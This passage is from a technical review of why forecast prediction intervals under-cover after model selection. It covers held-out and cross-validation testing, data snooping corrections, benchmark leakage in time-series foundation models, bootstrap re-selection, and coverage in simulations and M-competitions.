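| 1.25 | 88% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 61% |
| 2 | 67% | 48% |

A modest error in the standard deviation has a limited effect on coverage, but even at r = 1.25, 12% of future values fall outside a 95% interval, more than twice the intended 5%.

Consider a regression with five coefficients picked in advance and 50 observations. If the forecaster applies the usual correction to the residual variance but ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients, the actual standard deviation of the forecast errors is about 1.05 times the assumed one, and a 95% interval covers 94% of outcomes. Underestimating the variance by 25%, as in the worst of Berk's cases, would alone reduce coverage to 91%.

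The loss is larger in Freedman's experiment. After the screening, the usual estimate of the error variance would average about 0.79σ², while the true variance of the errors for new outcomes at the same predictor values would be about 1.31σ². So r is about 1.29, and a 95% interval based on the residuals would cover 87% of new outcomes. In Foster and Stine's example, r is above 3, and such an interval would cover less than half of new outcomes.

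The formula assumes that forecasts are right on average, so it leaves out the coverage lost when an interval is centered on the wrong value. When the autoregression in the earlier example was wrong, r was 1.9, which alone reduced coverage to 70%. Wrongly predicting a return to the mean reduced it further, to 34%.

### Wrong models and re-used data

An interval calculated after model selection can therefore have poor coverage because the chosen model is wrong or because the forecaster used the same data to choose and estimate it. Kabaila and Mainzer (2017), in *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection*, showed how to measure the two effects separately. They imagined an analyst who chooses a model on the real data, then calculates the interval from a complete second set of data from the same process. Any remaining shortfall in coverage must be due to choosing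 the wrong model. The difference between this interval's coverage and that of the ordinary interval is due to reusing the data.

They applied this to an analyst who wants a 95% confidence interval for one coefficient in a regression and drops a second variable if its coefficient isn't significant. Suppose the test uses a 10% significance level, the second variable's true effect is two standard errors from zero, and the estimates of the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.6. In a large sample, the analyst will wrongly drop the variable 36% of the time. The smaller model's interval is too narrow and centered on the wrong value, so even if it were computed from fresh data, it would contain the true value only 68% of the time. Across both outcomes of the test, coverage with fresh data would be 85%. Using the original data for the interval instead changes that by less than one percentage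 point, so almost all of the loss comes from choosing the wrong model.

Kabaila and Mainzer repeated the calculation for many sample sizes, correlations and significance levels. Whenever the lowest coverage was far below the nominal level, choosing the wrong model was the main cause. They concluded that using one part of the data to choose the model and the other to calculate the interval would not help. Averaging over the models might help, because the analyst would no longer rely completely on one model that may be wrong.

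This conclusion doesn't apply to every search. In Freedman's experiment, the final model includes unnecessary predictors but leaves out nothing that matters. If it were refitted to fresh data, the unnecessary coefficients would come out close to zero and standard regression intervals would have their full coverage, so the whole loss comes from re-using the data. A forecaster who screens dozens of weak predictors has mostly this problem. One who must choose between an autoregression and a random walk is closer to Kabaila and Mainzer's case, where computing the interval from fresh data won't make up for a bad choice of model.

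Kabaila and Mainzer also studied only confidence intervals for a coefficient, with two candidate models. A prediction interval must allow for the random error in the future value as well. For forecasts one step ahead, that error is often much larger than the uncertainty about the coefficients, so either problem would usually reduce a prediction interval's coverage by less.

Splitting the data leaves fewer observations for choosing the model. Faraway's *Data Splitting Strategies for Reducing the Effect of Model Selection on Inference* used simulations to compare several ways of splitting the data against using all of it for every step. The intervals were for the average outcome at given predictor values, which makes the effects of selection easier to see. Splitting generally made the predictions less accurate, and it didn't make the intervals consistently more reliable. The intervals became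 much worse when the analyst had to choose a transformation of the outcome, such as its logarithm or square root. With only part of the data, the analyst chose the wrong transformation more often, which biased the predictions.

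## Does testing on held-out data remove the problem?

A forecaster can avoid the optimism of in-sample errors by holding back some of the data, fitting a model to the rest, and measuring the model's errors on the part held back. These errors are a fair guide to the model's accuracy if the forecaster chose the model before seeing them. More often, forecasters test several models this way and keep the one with the smallest error. That error is usually small partly because of luck, so it again understates the error to expect on new data.

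### Ways of holding out data

In the simplest hold-out test, a forecaster with ten years of monthly sales fits a model to the first eight years and forecasts the last two. The hold-out sample comes at the end because a model tested on randomly chosen months could be fitted using the months on either side of them. This test exposes overfitting, but it covers only one period, which may be unusually easy or hard to forecast.

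In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster fits the model to the data up to one date, the origin, forecasts the next value, then moves the origin forward one period and forecasts again. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016) describes three versions. The forecaster can keep the first parameter estimates throughout, re-estimate them each time from all the data so far, or re-estimate them from a window of fixed length, such as the latest 60 months. Using all the data suits short series, while a fixed window works better when the process changes.

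Cross-validation gets more tests out of a short series. In its leave-one-out form, the forecaster removes each observation in turn, fits the model to all the others, including later ones, and predicts the missing value. Statisticians developed the method for independent data, but since the early 1990s many have believed that it also works for autoregressions if the shocks can't be predicted from earlier ones. Lusompa (2025) showed in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that it is generally biased even then.

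Suppose the forecaster leaves out July when fitting a first-order autoregression. July's value is no longer an outcome for the model to fit, but it is still the predictor of August's. July's shock therefore affects the estimated coefficient, and through it the prediction for July. On average, the cross-validation error is:

σ² + (squared error in predicting the mean) − 2 × (prediction × shock)

The last term averages zero with independent data but generally not in a time series, except for the final observation, which has no later data to influence. The term can also differ between models, so cross-validation may select the wrong one. Lusompa proves that the bias exists and notes that it shrinks as the series gets longer, but doesn't estimate its size. The bias is a reason for caution with short series, where leaving out a block of neighboring observations may help. A rolling-origin test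 avoids this bias because it never uses later data.

### The best of many

Suppose several models all have a true error of 10, measured as the standard deviation of their forecast errors. A test measures each model's error with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, which is about the noise in a test of 50 forecasts. The more models the forecaster compares, the lower the best measured error tends to be. The last column shows the results when the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between models.

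| Models compared | Winner's measured error, independent noise | Winner's measured error, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

If the noise in the measured errors were independent across models, a 95% interval based on the lowest measured error would cover about 90% of future values if the forecaster had compared 10 models, and 86% if they had compared 100. In practice, coverage usually falls by less, because the same shocks affect all models tested on the same months, so their errors rise and fall together.

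A test can be a good way to choose a model even if it gives a poor estimate of the chosen model's accuracy. If the models' true errors also varied around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the model with the lowest test error out of ten would have a true error of about 8.9 on average, compared with 10 for a model picked at random. But the chosen model's test error would average about 7.8.

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, review the theory of choosing models by their accuracy on held-out data. If the test period is a fixed share of the data, choosing the most accurate model is much like choosing by the AIC in large samples, and the AIC accepts a useless extra parameter about 16% of the time. Some forecasters adopt the more complex model only if it is more accurate by a statistically significant margin. This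 rule favors the simpler model, but Costantini and Kunst argue that it has no benefit in large samples.

### Choices about the test itself

The forecaster also decides where the test period begins. According to Brooks and colleagues, studies often use two thirds or more of the data for fitting, usually without giving a reason. Someone who tries several split dates and reports the most favorable is again searching for a good result. In 2012, Hansen and Timmermann, and separately Rossi and Inoue, published adjustments to significance tests that allow for this. Brooks and colleagues would instead start forecasting as early as possible and give the early errors less weight, because they come from imprecise estimates. In their simulations with small samples, this picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual approach, though they don't prove that their weights are the best.

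The result of a held-out test can depend on the period and the benchmark. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) compared 19 forecasts of US inflation in rolling-origin tests over two periods. The table gives the root mean squared errors of four of them for consumer prices.

| Forecast based on | 1970–1983 | 1984–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's inflation | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| The past year's inflation | 2.80 | 1.21 |
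| Unemployment (the Phillips curve) | 2.64 | 1.39 |
| Building permits | 2.11 | 1.58 |

In 1999 Stock and Watson reported that the Phillips curve beat a forecast of no change. Two years later Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that it didn't. Stock and Watson had used last month's inflation as their no-change forecast, while Atkeson and Ohanian had used the past year's, which was far more accurate after 1984. The building-permits model ranked first of all 19 models in the earlier period's fourteen years of held-out forecasts, but sixteenth in the later period.

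A poor error measure can also hide real differences between models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested four sizes of one forecasting model on daily rainfall. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days for every model size. A standard measure based on the median gave the smallest model exactly the same score as each larger one in at least 97% of the tests.

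### Correcting for the search

The most direct remedy is to set aside a final sample that plays no part in the search. The forecaster fits the models to the earliest data, chooses between them on the next stretch, and measures the chosen model's error on the last. In the example above, the best of 100 equally good models would then show an error of about 10 on average instead of 7.5. The final sample can be used only once, because it becomes part of the search if the forecaster revises the model after a disappointing result. Setting it aside also leaves less data for fitting and choosing models, and a short final sample measures the error imprecisely.

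Nested validation repeats the model search many times so that the final test covers the whole data set. For a time series, the forecaster hides all data after a chosen point, called the origin, and runs the entire search on the earlier data, including any tests used to compare candidates. The forecaster uses the selected model to predict the next value, then moves the origin forward and starts the search again. The search may select different models at different origins, so the average error describes the whole procedure rather than any one model.

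Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *Overfitting in Model Selection and Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used cross-validation to estimate a method's error rate on 13 data sets. The task was classification, such as diagnosing a disease, not forecasting. They compared tuning the method's two settings once on all the data beforehand with tuning them afresh within each round. Tuning beforehand made the error rate look lower on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points. These gaps were often as large as the differences between competing methods.

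The search can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared the two-setting method with a more flexible version with many more settings to tune. On heart disease data, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion, but its error rate on new cases was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one. Nested validation would reveal this loss of accuracy but wouldn't prevent it.

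A different approach is to ask whether the winner's advantage could be luck. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that accounts for every model in the search:

1. For each model and each date in the test period, subtract the model's squared error from that of a simple benchmark. The average of these differences is the model's advantage.
2. Record the largest advantage among all the models.
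3. Create an artificial test period by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with repetition, using the same dates for every model. The blocks preserve the dependence between neighboring dates.
4. Recalculate each model's advantage and subtract its original advantage, which imitates a world where no model beats the benchmark. Record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the one from step 2.

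White applied this test to daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1991 to 1994. He built 3,654 models from every combination of three out of 29 trading indicators, and his benchmark was a constant return. The best model's root mean squared error was 0.6% lower than the benchmark's. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.11, low enough that a researcher might have looked further. Accounting for the search raised the p-value to 0.37. The test's reliability depends on how complete the record of the search is, and that record should include models that other researchers have tried on the same data. The test also doesn't give a corrected estimate of the best model's error.

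The model confidence set that Hansen and colleagues developed can keep several models instead of one. The procedure first tests whether all the candidates are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the model that performed worst and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. With enough data, the remaining set contains the best candidate with at least the chosen probability.

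For consumer-price inflation in 1970–1983, seven of the 19 forecasts remained in the set at the 75% level. In 1984–1996, when inflation was calmer, 18 remained. A forecaster who published an interval from one of those 18 would have ignored 17 others that the data could not rule out. The method compares only the models on the original list, and it assumes that their average relative accuracy stays constant. The building-permits result makes that assumption doubtful over long periods.

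### Evidence that re-using a test set does little harm

In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found much less overfitting than this reasoning might suggest. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions on the website Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 entries. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on a public part of the test set, but a private part decided the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would make private scores worse than public ones. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, including one with 35,000 entries. Even among the top entries, the gaps were typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

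The exceptions mostly had small test sets or public and private parts that differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum. In the earlier example, the best of 100 models would show an error of 9.8 with 10,000 independent forecasts, compared with 7.5 with 50. But a single monthly series would take more than 800 years to provide that many. Kaggle also usually split its test sets at random, so both parts came from the same population, whereas a forecaster's test data always come from before the period being forecast. Roelofs and colleagues didn't study regression competitions, and they thought that changes in the data might be a more pressing problem than re-using test sets.

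### Leakage in forecasting benchmarks

Developers train newer forecasting models, called pretrained models or time series foundation models, on a huge collection of series, and users then apply them to new series without refitting them. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test series. But the training collections and the benchmarks often come from the same public archives, so a model's training data may include the data used to test it.

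Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the publications on 22 models. Only 6% had never been part of any model's training data. The overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename and rescale data. For example, one set of electricity records appears under at least three names. A low error doesn't prove that a model was trained on a series, because smooth or strongly seasonal series are easy to predict anyway (*TSFMAudit*, 2026).

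A model can also benefit from related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast ridership on the Madrid metro in 2024 with a model that had never seen metro data. When the training data included bus, road and train traffic from the test period, the average error was 43% lower than when those series ended before it. This was an extreme case, because nearly all the training series were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues then trained a small model on 484 series to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Extending the data for seven foreign and US stock indices through the 2020 crash reduced the error by about 12% up to the start of May, but made almost no difference after that.

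The best measurement for a released model suggests that direct exposure has a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues tested Chronos, a family of pretrained models, on rain gauges whose records were in its training files and on nearby gauges whose records were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training files, apparently because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that exposure could plausibly have reduced the models' loss, a score based on the probability they gave to the actual values, by at most 5% to 6%. The comparison could reliably detect only a reduction of 11.5% or more.

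Copies of series were planted in the training data of six models. Five forecast the copied series detectably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth never did. Chronos had probably seen each day of the rainfall records about once, which is below that range. But TimesFM, a different model family, also improved after training on near-copies, so the reassuring result for Chronos may not apply to other models.

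Testing only on data recorded after training ended would prevent both kinds of leakage. Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to be later than the training data of every model in the comparison, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents a benchmark designed for regular updates with new data. Testing on later data makes comparisons between models fairer, but a change in one model's score after its cutoff date doesn't measure leakage. Yang and colleagues' data include rain gauges that were not in one Chronos model's training files for either 2010–2014 or the period from mid-2024 onwards. The model's loss at these gauges was about 8% lower in the later period because the weather was easier to forecast.

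Rankings can be unstable even without leakage. *It's TIME* (2026) reports that gains on popular forecasting benchmarks have slowed, which makes progress hard to distinguish from noise. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roque and others, who found that 46% of the models they compared could each be made to look best by choosing four favorable test sets. Newer data wouldn't prevent this, because researchers would still choose which test sets to report.

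## In simulations, how much coverage does model selection cost, and does repeating the selection restore it?

When prediction intervals fail on real data, the forecaster may have chosen the wrong model or the process may have changed, and a held-out test can't separate these causes. A simulation can separate them because the researcher invents the process. The researcher generates many series from it and forecasts each one twice, once with the true structure given in advance and once with a structure chosen from the data. The difference in coverage between the two sets of forecasts is the coverage lost through selection.

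### Known order, chosen order

Peter Ellis made this comparison in his freerangestats.info post on prediction intervals. He simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, in which each change in the series depends on the previous change and the previous shock:

changeₜ = 0.5 × changeₜ₋₁ + shockₜ + 0.5 × shockₜ₋₁

The three numbers in the name are the model's order: how many past changes it uses, how many times the forecaster takes differences of the series, and how many past shocks it uses. Ellis fitted models to the first 90 observations of each series and forecast the last ten. One set of forecasts used the true order, so he estimated only the coefficients. For the other set, an automatic procedure called auto.arima chose all three numbers from the data.

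The 80% and 95% intervals contained only slightly fewer values than they should have when the order was known, but coverage was noticeably lower when the procedure chose the order from the data. The shortfall grew with the forecast horizon. Ellis suspected that the procedure sometimes differenced the series the wrong number of times, which matters most for distant forecasts.

A wrong order can have this effect even when the differencing is right. Suppose the forecaster chooses an ARIMA(0,1,2), in which each change depends only on the current shock and the two before it. If this model were fitted to a very long series from Ellis's process, its coefficients would be about 0.96 and 0.33. The variance of its one-step errors would be only 3% larger than the true model's, so a forecaster with 90 observations often could not rule it out. Its 95% interval would have full coverage one step ahead but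 would contain only about 89% of values ten steps ahead, because a shock of 1 eventually raises the series by 3 in the true process and by only 2.3 in the fitted model.

Fresoli found a similar dependence on the forecast horizon in simulated vector autoregressions, which forecast several related series together. Allowing for parameter uncertainty improved the forecast regions most, but model uncertainty became important for distant forecasts in persistent systems, where shocks fade slowly. These results only partly support Chatfield's ranking of model uncertainty above parameter uncertainty. *Model Selection Uncertainty and Dynamic Models*, a paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, presents the two as likely to be of comparable size.

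### The cost in regression

Dustin and Clarke (2023), in *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's*, simulated regression data with 25 candidate predictors, of which only four affected the outcome. They selected predictors with the AIC and calculated standard 95% prediction intervals from the chosen model. The intervals covered 88% of new outcomes with 50 observations, 91% with 100 and 92% with 200.

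With 50 observations, the intervals had an average width of 3.63, close to the 3.65 a forecaster would have needed even if they knew the true coefficients and the size of the random errors. The intervals were therefore too narrow for a forecaster who had to find the model among 25 candidates.

Hong and colleagues, whose theoretical work attributed such failures to overfitting, also studied the AIC's effect on predictions. In *On Prediction of Future Insurance Claims When the Model Is Uncertain* (2018), they simulated ten useless predictors and found that the forecast distribution after selection was slightly narrower than the one from the true model. In some data sets, it was also centered in a different place. They advised actuaries to keep all the predictors and skip the selection.

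That advice suits a regression with few predictors and a moderate number of observations. Following it loses some precision, but standard regression intervals allow for that. Forecasters of time series have a similar reason to prefer too many lags to too few. Berkowitz and Kilian (1996), in *Recent Developments in Bootstrapping Time Series*, report that in small and moderate samples, intervals were much closer to nominal coverage with the number of lags chosen by the AIC than by a stricter criterion. Stricter criteria tend to result in too few lags, and leaving out a lag that matters does more damage than including a useless one.

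### How to repeat the selection

A forecaster who wants to keep the selection step can try to measure its effect with a bootstrap, which uses the fitted model to generate many artificial series. In the standard version, the forecaster chooses the model's order once, on the real data, and applies it to every artificial series. The results then show how much the estimated coefficients vary but not how much the choice of order varies. Berkowitz and Kilian credit Guido Masarotto, in 1990, and Kilian with the remedy, which is to choose the order again on each artificial series. For a forecast, the procedure can work like this:

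1. Fit a model to the real series and keep its residuals, shifted so that they average zero.
2. Draw residuals at random, with repetition, and feed them through the fitted model to make an artificial series as long as the real one.
3. Choose the order afresh on the artificial series, using the same rule as on the real one.
4. Estimate the chosen model on the artificial series, then use it to forecast from the last real observations.
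5. Simulate a future value from the model in step 1, starting from the same observations and drawing new residuals. Subtract the forecast from it to get a forecast error.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least a thousand times. For a 95% interval, find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the errors, and add them to the real forecast.

If step 3 picks different orders for different artificial series, the forecasts vary more and the interval usually gets wider. If it picks the same order almost every time, the interval is nearly the same as the standard bootstrap's.

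Kilian (1998), in *Accounting for Lag Order Uncertainty in Autoregressions*, tested repeated selection on confidence intervals for impulse responses, which are estimates of how a shock affects a set of economic variables over time. Ignoring uncertainty about the number of lags could seriously reduce the intervals' coverage. Choosing the number again on each artificial series improved coverage in small samples and took little extra computing. In large samples, where the data are usually enough to determine the number of lags, the two methods gave similar results.

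Impulse responses are closely related to forecasts several steps ahead. Alonso, Peña and Romo (2004) made this connection in *Introducing Model Uncertainty in Time Series Bootstrap* and proposed several ways to include the selection step in a bootstrap for prediction intervals.

### Does coverage return?

*Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders* (Lu and Wang, 2020) reports coverage for one-step forecasts of four simulated processes, each run with normal errors and with errors more prone to extreme values. The candidates were ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing) with zero to five past values and zero to five past shocks, which gave 36 possible orders.

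Their simpler method chose the order once, with the AIC, and then used a standard bootstrap. The other method first generated 1,000 artificial series and counted how often each order was selected. It then simulated forecast errors for each selected order and pooled them in proportion to those counts. The table shows results for 95% intervals, averaged over all eight designs.

| Observations | Coverage, order chosen once | Coverage, order chosen repeatedly | Extra width from repeating |
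|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.6% | 95.6% | 15% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 96.8% | 9% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 96.3% | 11% |
| 400 | 95.4% | 96.5% | 3% |

Choosing the order once lowered coverage by more than three percentage points with 25 observations, but by less than one with 50 or more. Repeating the selection restored coverage in the shortest series and raised it above the target in the longer ones. Coverage fell more for simple processes, because the AIC tended to choose orders that were too high. For a process with one past value, one past shock and normal errors, a single choice gave 91.9% coverage with 25 observations. Repeating the selection raised coverage to 98.7% but made the interval 43% wider.

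These figures are less reliable than they look. According to the published formulas, Lu and Wang tested the intervals on future values generated from the fitted model instead of the true process, which leaves out errors in the fitted coefficients. The formulas also imply that each figure comes from a single interval, which would explain why the widths rise and fall erratically as the series get longer. One block of results appears twice, once for 200 observations and once for 25 observations of a different process, so the table above omits the 200-observation results. The pooled interval also leaves out disagreements between the orders' point forecasts, because the pooling compares each order's forecasts with future values simulated from a model of the same order.

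Repeating the selection worked less well in the regression studies. In Dustin and Clarke's simulations with 50 observations, it raised coverage from 88% to 99% but widened the average interval from 3.63 to 8.8. Their bootstrap resampled the observations, and a resample of 50 contains only about 32 distinct ones. That is very few for choosing among 25 predictors, which probably explains much of the extra width. With 200 observations, coverage was 91% with the bootstrap and 92% without it. In Hong and colleagues' smaller regressions, the bootstrap's forecast distribution was still slightly too narrow.

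Dustin and Clarke had better results when they kept the usual formula but set its multiplier by repeatedly splitting the data and checking coverage on the part held back. With 50 observations and selection by the AIC, this gave a multiplier of 2.95 instead of 1.96. The intervals covered 98% of outcomes and were 5.5 wide, which was still wider than necessary but much narrower than the bootstrap's.

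Repeating the selection also does not correct other faults in the estimates. Berkowitz and Kilian simulated an interest rate and calculated 90% intervals for its response to a shock over the next 16 quarters. They chose the number of lags again on every artificial series, but coverage stayed below 90% at all three sample sizes, from 80 to 480 observations. One reason is that least-squares estimates of an autoregression are biased in small samples, and refitting the model to artificial series adds more bias of the same kind. Correcting the estimated responses for bias improved coverage considerably.

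### Nine processes and a pretrained model

The studies so far used only a few kinds of process. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, used nine, with series of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations. They simulated 200 series for each combination of process and length, 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 values of each. They compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026. TimesFM-3 gives only every tenth percentile of its forecast distribution, from the 10th to the 90th, so the widest interval they could test was 80%.

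The two main classical methods select a model for each series, while TimesFM-3 does no selection. AutoARIMA uses unit-root tests to decide on differencing and chooses the rest of the order with the AICc, a version of the AIC with a heavier penalty in small samples. AutoETS uses the AICc to choose among forms of exponential smoothing, with or without a trend and a seasonal pattern.

Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's coverage stayed between 80.2% and 83.4% at every series length. The classical methods covered too few values with 24 observations but covered at least 80% with 96 or more. The results for individual processes, averaged over the four lengths, are less reassuring.

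| Simulated process | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order autoregression | 77.7% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| ARMA(1,1) | 76.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with upward drift | 70.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 75.6% | 66.1% | 84.6% |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Slowly moving level with one large jump | 98.6% | 98.7% | 85.9% |
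| Growth that levels off | 83.3% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Irregular demand with many zeros | 83.6% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 76.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |

AutoARIMA's coverage averaged 79.4% over all nine processes, but only 77.0% without the process with the jump. The jump made the estimated variance much too large, so the intervals became very wide and contained almost every actual value. On the four ARIMA processes, where AutoARIMA could have found the true model, its coverage ranged from 70.6% to 77.7%. The lowest figure came from a process very similar to Ellis's, and TimesFM-3's coverage was just as low on it.

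Ebrahim and El-Kotory didn't report coverage for models given the true order, so the table doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of errors in the coefficients. In their comparison of point forecasts, with 24 observations from the first three processes in the table, choosing the order made AutoARIMA's errors 10% to 14% larger than those of a model given the true order. An interval that covered exactly 80% of outcomes with the smaller errors would cover about 75% with the larger ones.

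Selection can also fail because a series is too short to reveal its structure. With two years of monthly data from the seasonal exponential-smoothing process, AutoETS didn't choose a seasonal model for any of the 200 series, even though the true model was among its candidates. Its average error was 2.7 times that of repeating the previous year's values. Accuracy also depends on the software. On one set of seasonal series, the Python version of AutoETS that Ebrahim and El-Kotory used had more than twice the average error of the equivalent R function, because its optimizer returned a poor parameter value.

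TimesFM-3's steady average doesn't prove that avoiding selection gives reliable intervals. Its coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and length. Google trained it partly on synthetic series, some with autoregressive and seasonal patterns, so it may have had an advantage on simulated data. In a test with a longer horizon, its coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over steps 25 to 48, while AutoARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

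### When the true model is not a candidate

Ellis, Lu and Wang, and Dustin and Clarke all included the true model among the candidates, so selection could find it, and the loss of coverage generally shrank as the data increased. With real data, the true process may not be among the candidates, however long the series is. Ellis also left out outliers and changes in the process, and he expected real results to be worse for these reasons.

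Intervals aren't always too narrow when the candidate models exclude the true process. Three of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's processes (the jump, the growth that levels off and the irregular demand) belonged to neither classical family, yet AutoARIMA's coverage was above 80% on all three. But they placed the jump within the data used for fitting, because no method can predict one in the forecast period. Their simulation therefore doesn't test the sudden future changes that Chatfield blamed for most major failures of the standard formula.

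The bootstrap is also limited to repeating the parts of a search that the forecaster can write down as rules. In Chatfield's insurance dispute, a program could have repeated the choice of lags on thousands of artificial series, but not easily his decision to drop six months of data because of one strange figure. The interval would therefore have been calculated as if he had planned to use the shortened series from the start.

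Even when the search is fully recorded, a deeper problem remains, because every artificial series comes from one fitted model. Berkowitz and Kilian warn that resampling can preserve and possibly magnify that model's faults. In the earlier example, the series was 5 above its mean and the autoregression gave a ten-step interval of −2.7 to 3.8. Suppose the forecaster bootstraps from the autoregression, and selection picks the random walk for a fifth of the artificial series. In those cases the forecast is 5, but the simulated future values center on 0.54 because the autoregression generated them. The errors are mostly negative, so adding them to the real forecast extends the interval downward, to about −5.8 to 3.6. If the real series is a random walk, its future values center on 5. The new interval is almost 50% wider than the old one, but it would contain only 33% of those values, compared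 with 34% before.

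## How often do intervals fail on real series, and is model selection to blame?

In large studies of real business and economic series, 95% intervals have usually contained between 71% and 87% of later values. In simulations, model selection mostly reduces coverage by less than this shortfall, so the shortfall must have other causes too.

### Coverage in forecasting competitions

The largest counts come from the M-competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organizers hold back the end of each time series and compare how well different methods forecast it. The first competition used 1,001 annual, quarterly and monthly series, with forecasts up to 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

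Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence Intervals*, checked intervals on all 1,001 series. About the right share of the observations used to fit the models fell outside the intervals, but the share of later values outside them was much higher for most series, horizons and methods. Since the intervals described past errors well, a badly chosen error distribution is unlikely to be the main fault. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, found that the differences between fitting errors and forecasting errors were "quite large and somewhat variable", so no single correction would suit every series.

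*A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) reports how often prediction intervals contained the actual values. Gardner forecast the 1,001 series with one family of methods, exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually flattens out. To set the intervals, he measured the method's errors at each horizon within the fitting period and multiplied their standard deviation by 1.96, rather than using a theoretical variance. He also tried a multiplier of 4.47, which by Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval containing at least 95% of any distribution, provided the mean and standard deviation are right.

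| Steps ahead | Coverage with multiplier 1.96 | Coverage with multiplier 4.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| 12 | 77.2% | 97.7% |
| 18 | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| All horizons | 78.2% | 96.4% |

The low figure at six steps is partly due to the annual series, many of which are very short and which have no forecasts beyond six steps. The wider intervals were too wide one step ahead, and Chatfield warns that intervals widened in this way can have little practical use.

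The two columns together show that some of the later errors were extremely large. If the later errors had been normally distributed but larger than the fitting errors, the ordinary intervals' coverage of 78.2% would imply a standard deviation about 1.6 times as large. The wider intervals would then have missed only 0.5% of values, but they missed 3.6%. Abrupt changes in some series could explain this, but so could fitting errors that were a much worse guide to later errors in some series than in others. Gardner points to the many series whose trend changed direction after the forecasts were made. In one quarterly series with a drastic change of trend, the ordinary interval contained only three of the eight later values.

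Gardner used one family of methods throughout, so his forecasts involved little selection. On a subset of 111 series, his 95% intervals covered 79.1% of values. He cites Lusk and Belhadjali, who found about 80% coverage for ARMA models on the same series. Fitting an ARMA model normally involves choosing its order for each series, yet coverage was no worse than with Gardner's methods.

*A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) presents a system that can use the AIC to choose among many forms of exponential smoothing, and applies it to data from the first and third M-competitions. According to Hyndsight, the 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of held-out values, a range that includes Gardner's result.

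The fourth competition, M4, was the first to evaluate intervals as well as point forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. The organizers scored the intervals and recorded how far each method's coverage was from 95%, according to *M4 competition*, a page from MOFC, the center that ran the contest. The two methods with the most accurate point forecasts also got their 95% intervals right. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* describes them as the first methods known to the organizers that had not considerably underestimated uncertainty.

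### Fertility forecasts

Intervals can be reliable on average but fail badly for one group. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of the total fertility rate, roughly the number of births per woman, for 144 countries and territories. They forecast the 15 years after 1995, 2000 and 2006, each time using only earlier data.

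One of the models was BayesTFR, which underlies the United Nations' fertility projections. Overall, its 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the actual values. But for populations that started at 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, coverage fell to about 63% in years 11 to 15. Over all 15 years, 19.6% of the values in this group fell below the interval, almost twice the intended 10%.

BayesTFR assumes that fertility eventually moves towards a long-term level after its historical decline. Its developers first estimated this recovery from 21 countries, 19 of them European. In the test, the model predicted average increases for populations starting below about 1.66 births per woman, but fertility rose on average only in those starting below about 1.5. The developers had built the recovery into the model's structure, so a search for the best-fitting model did not cause this failure.

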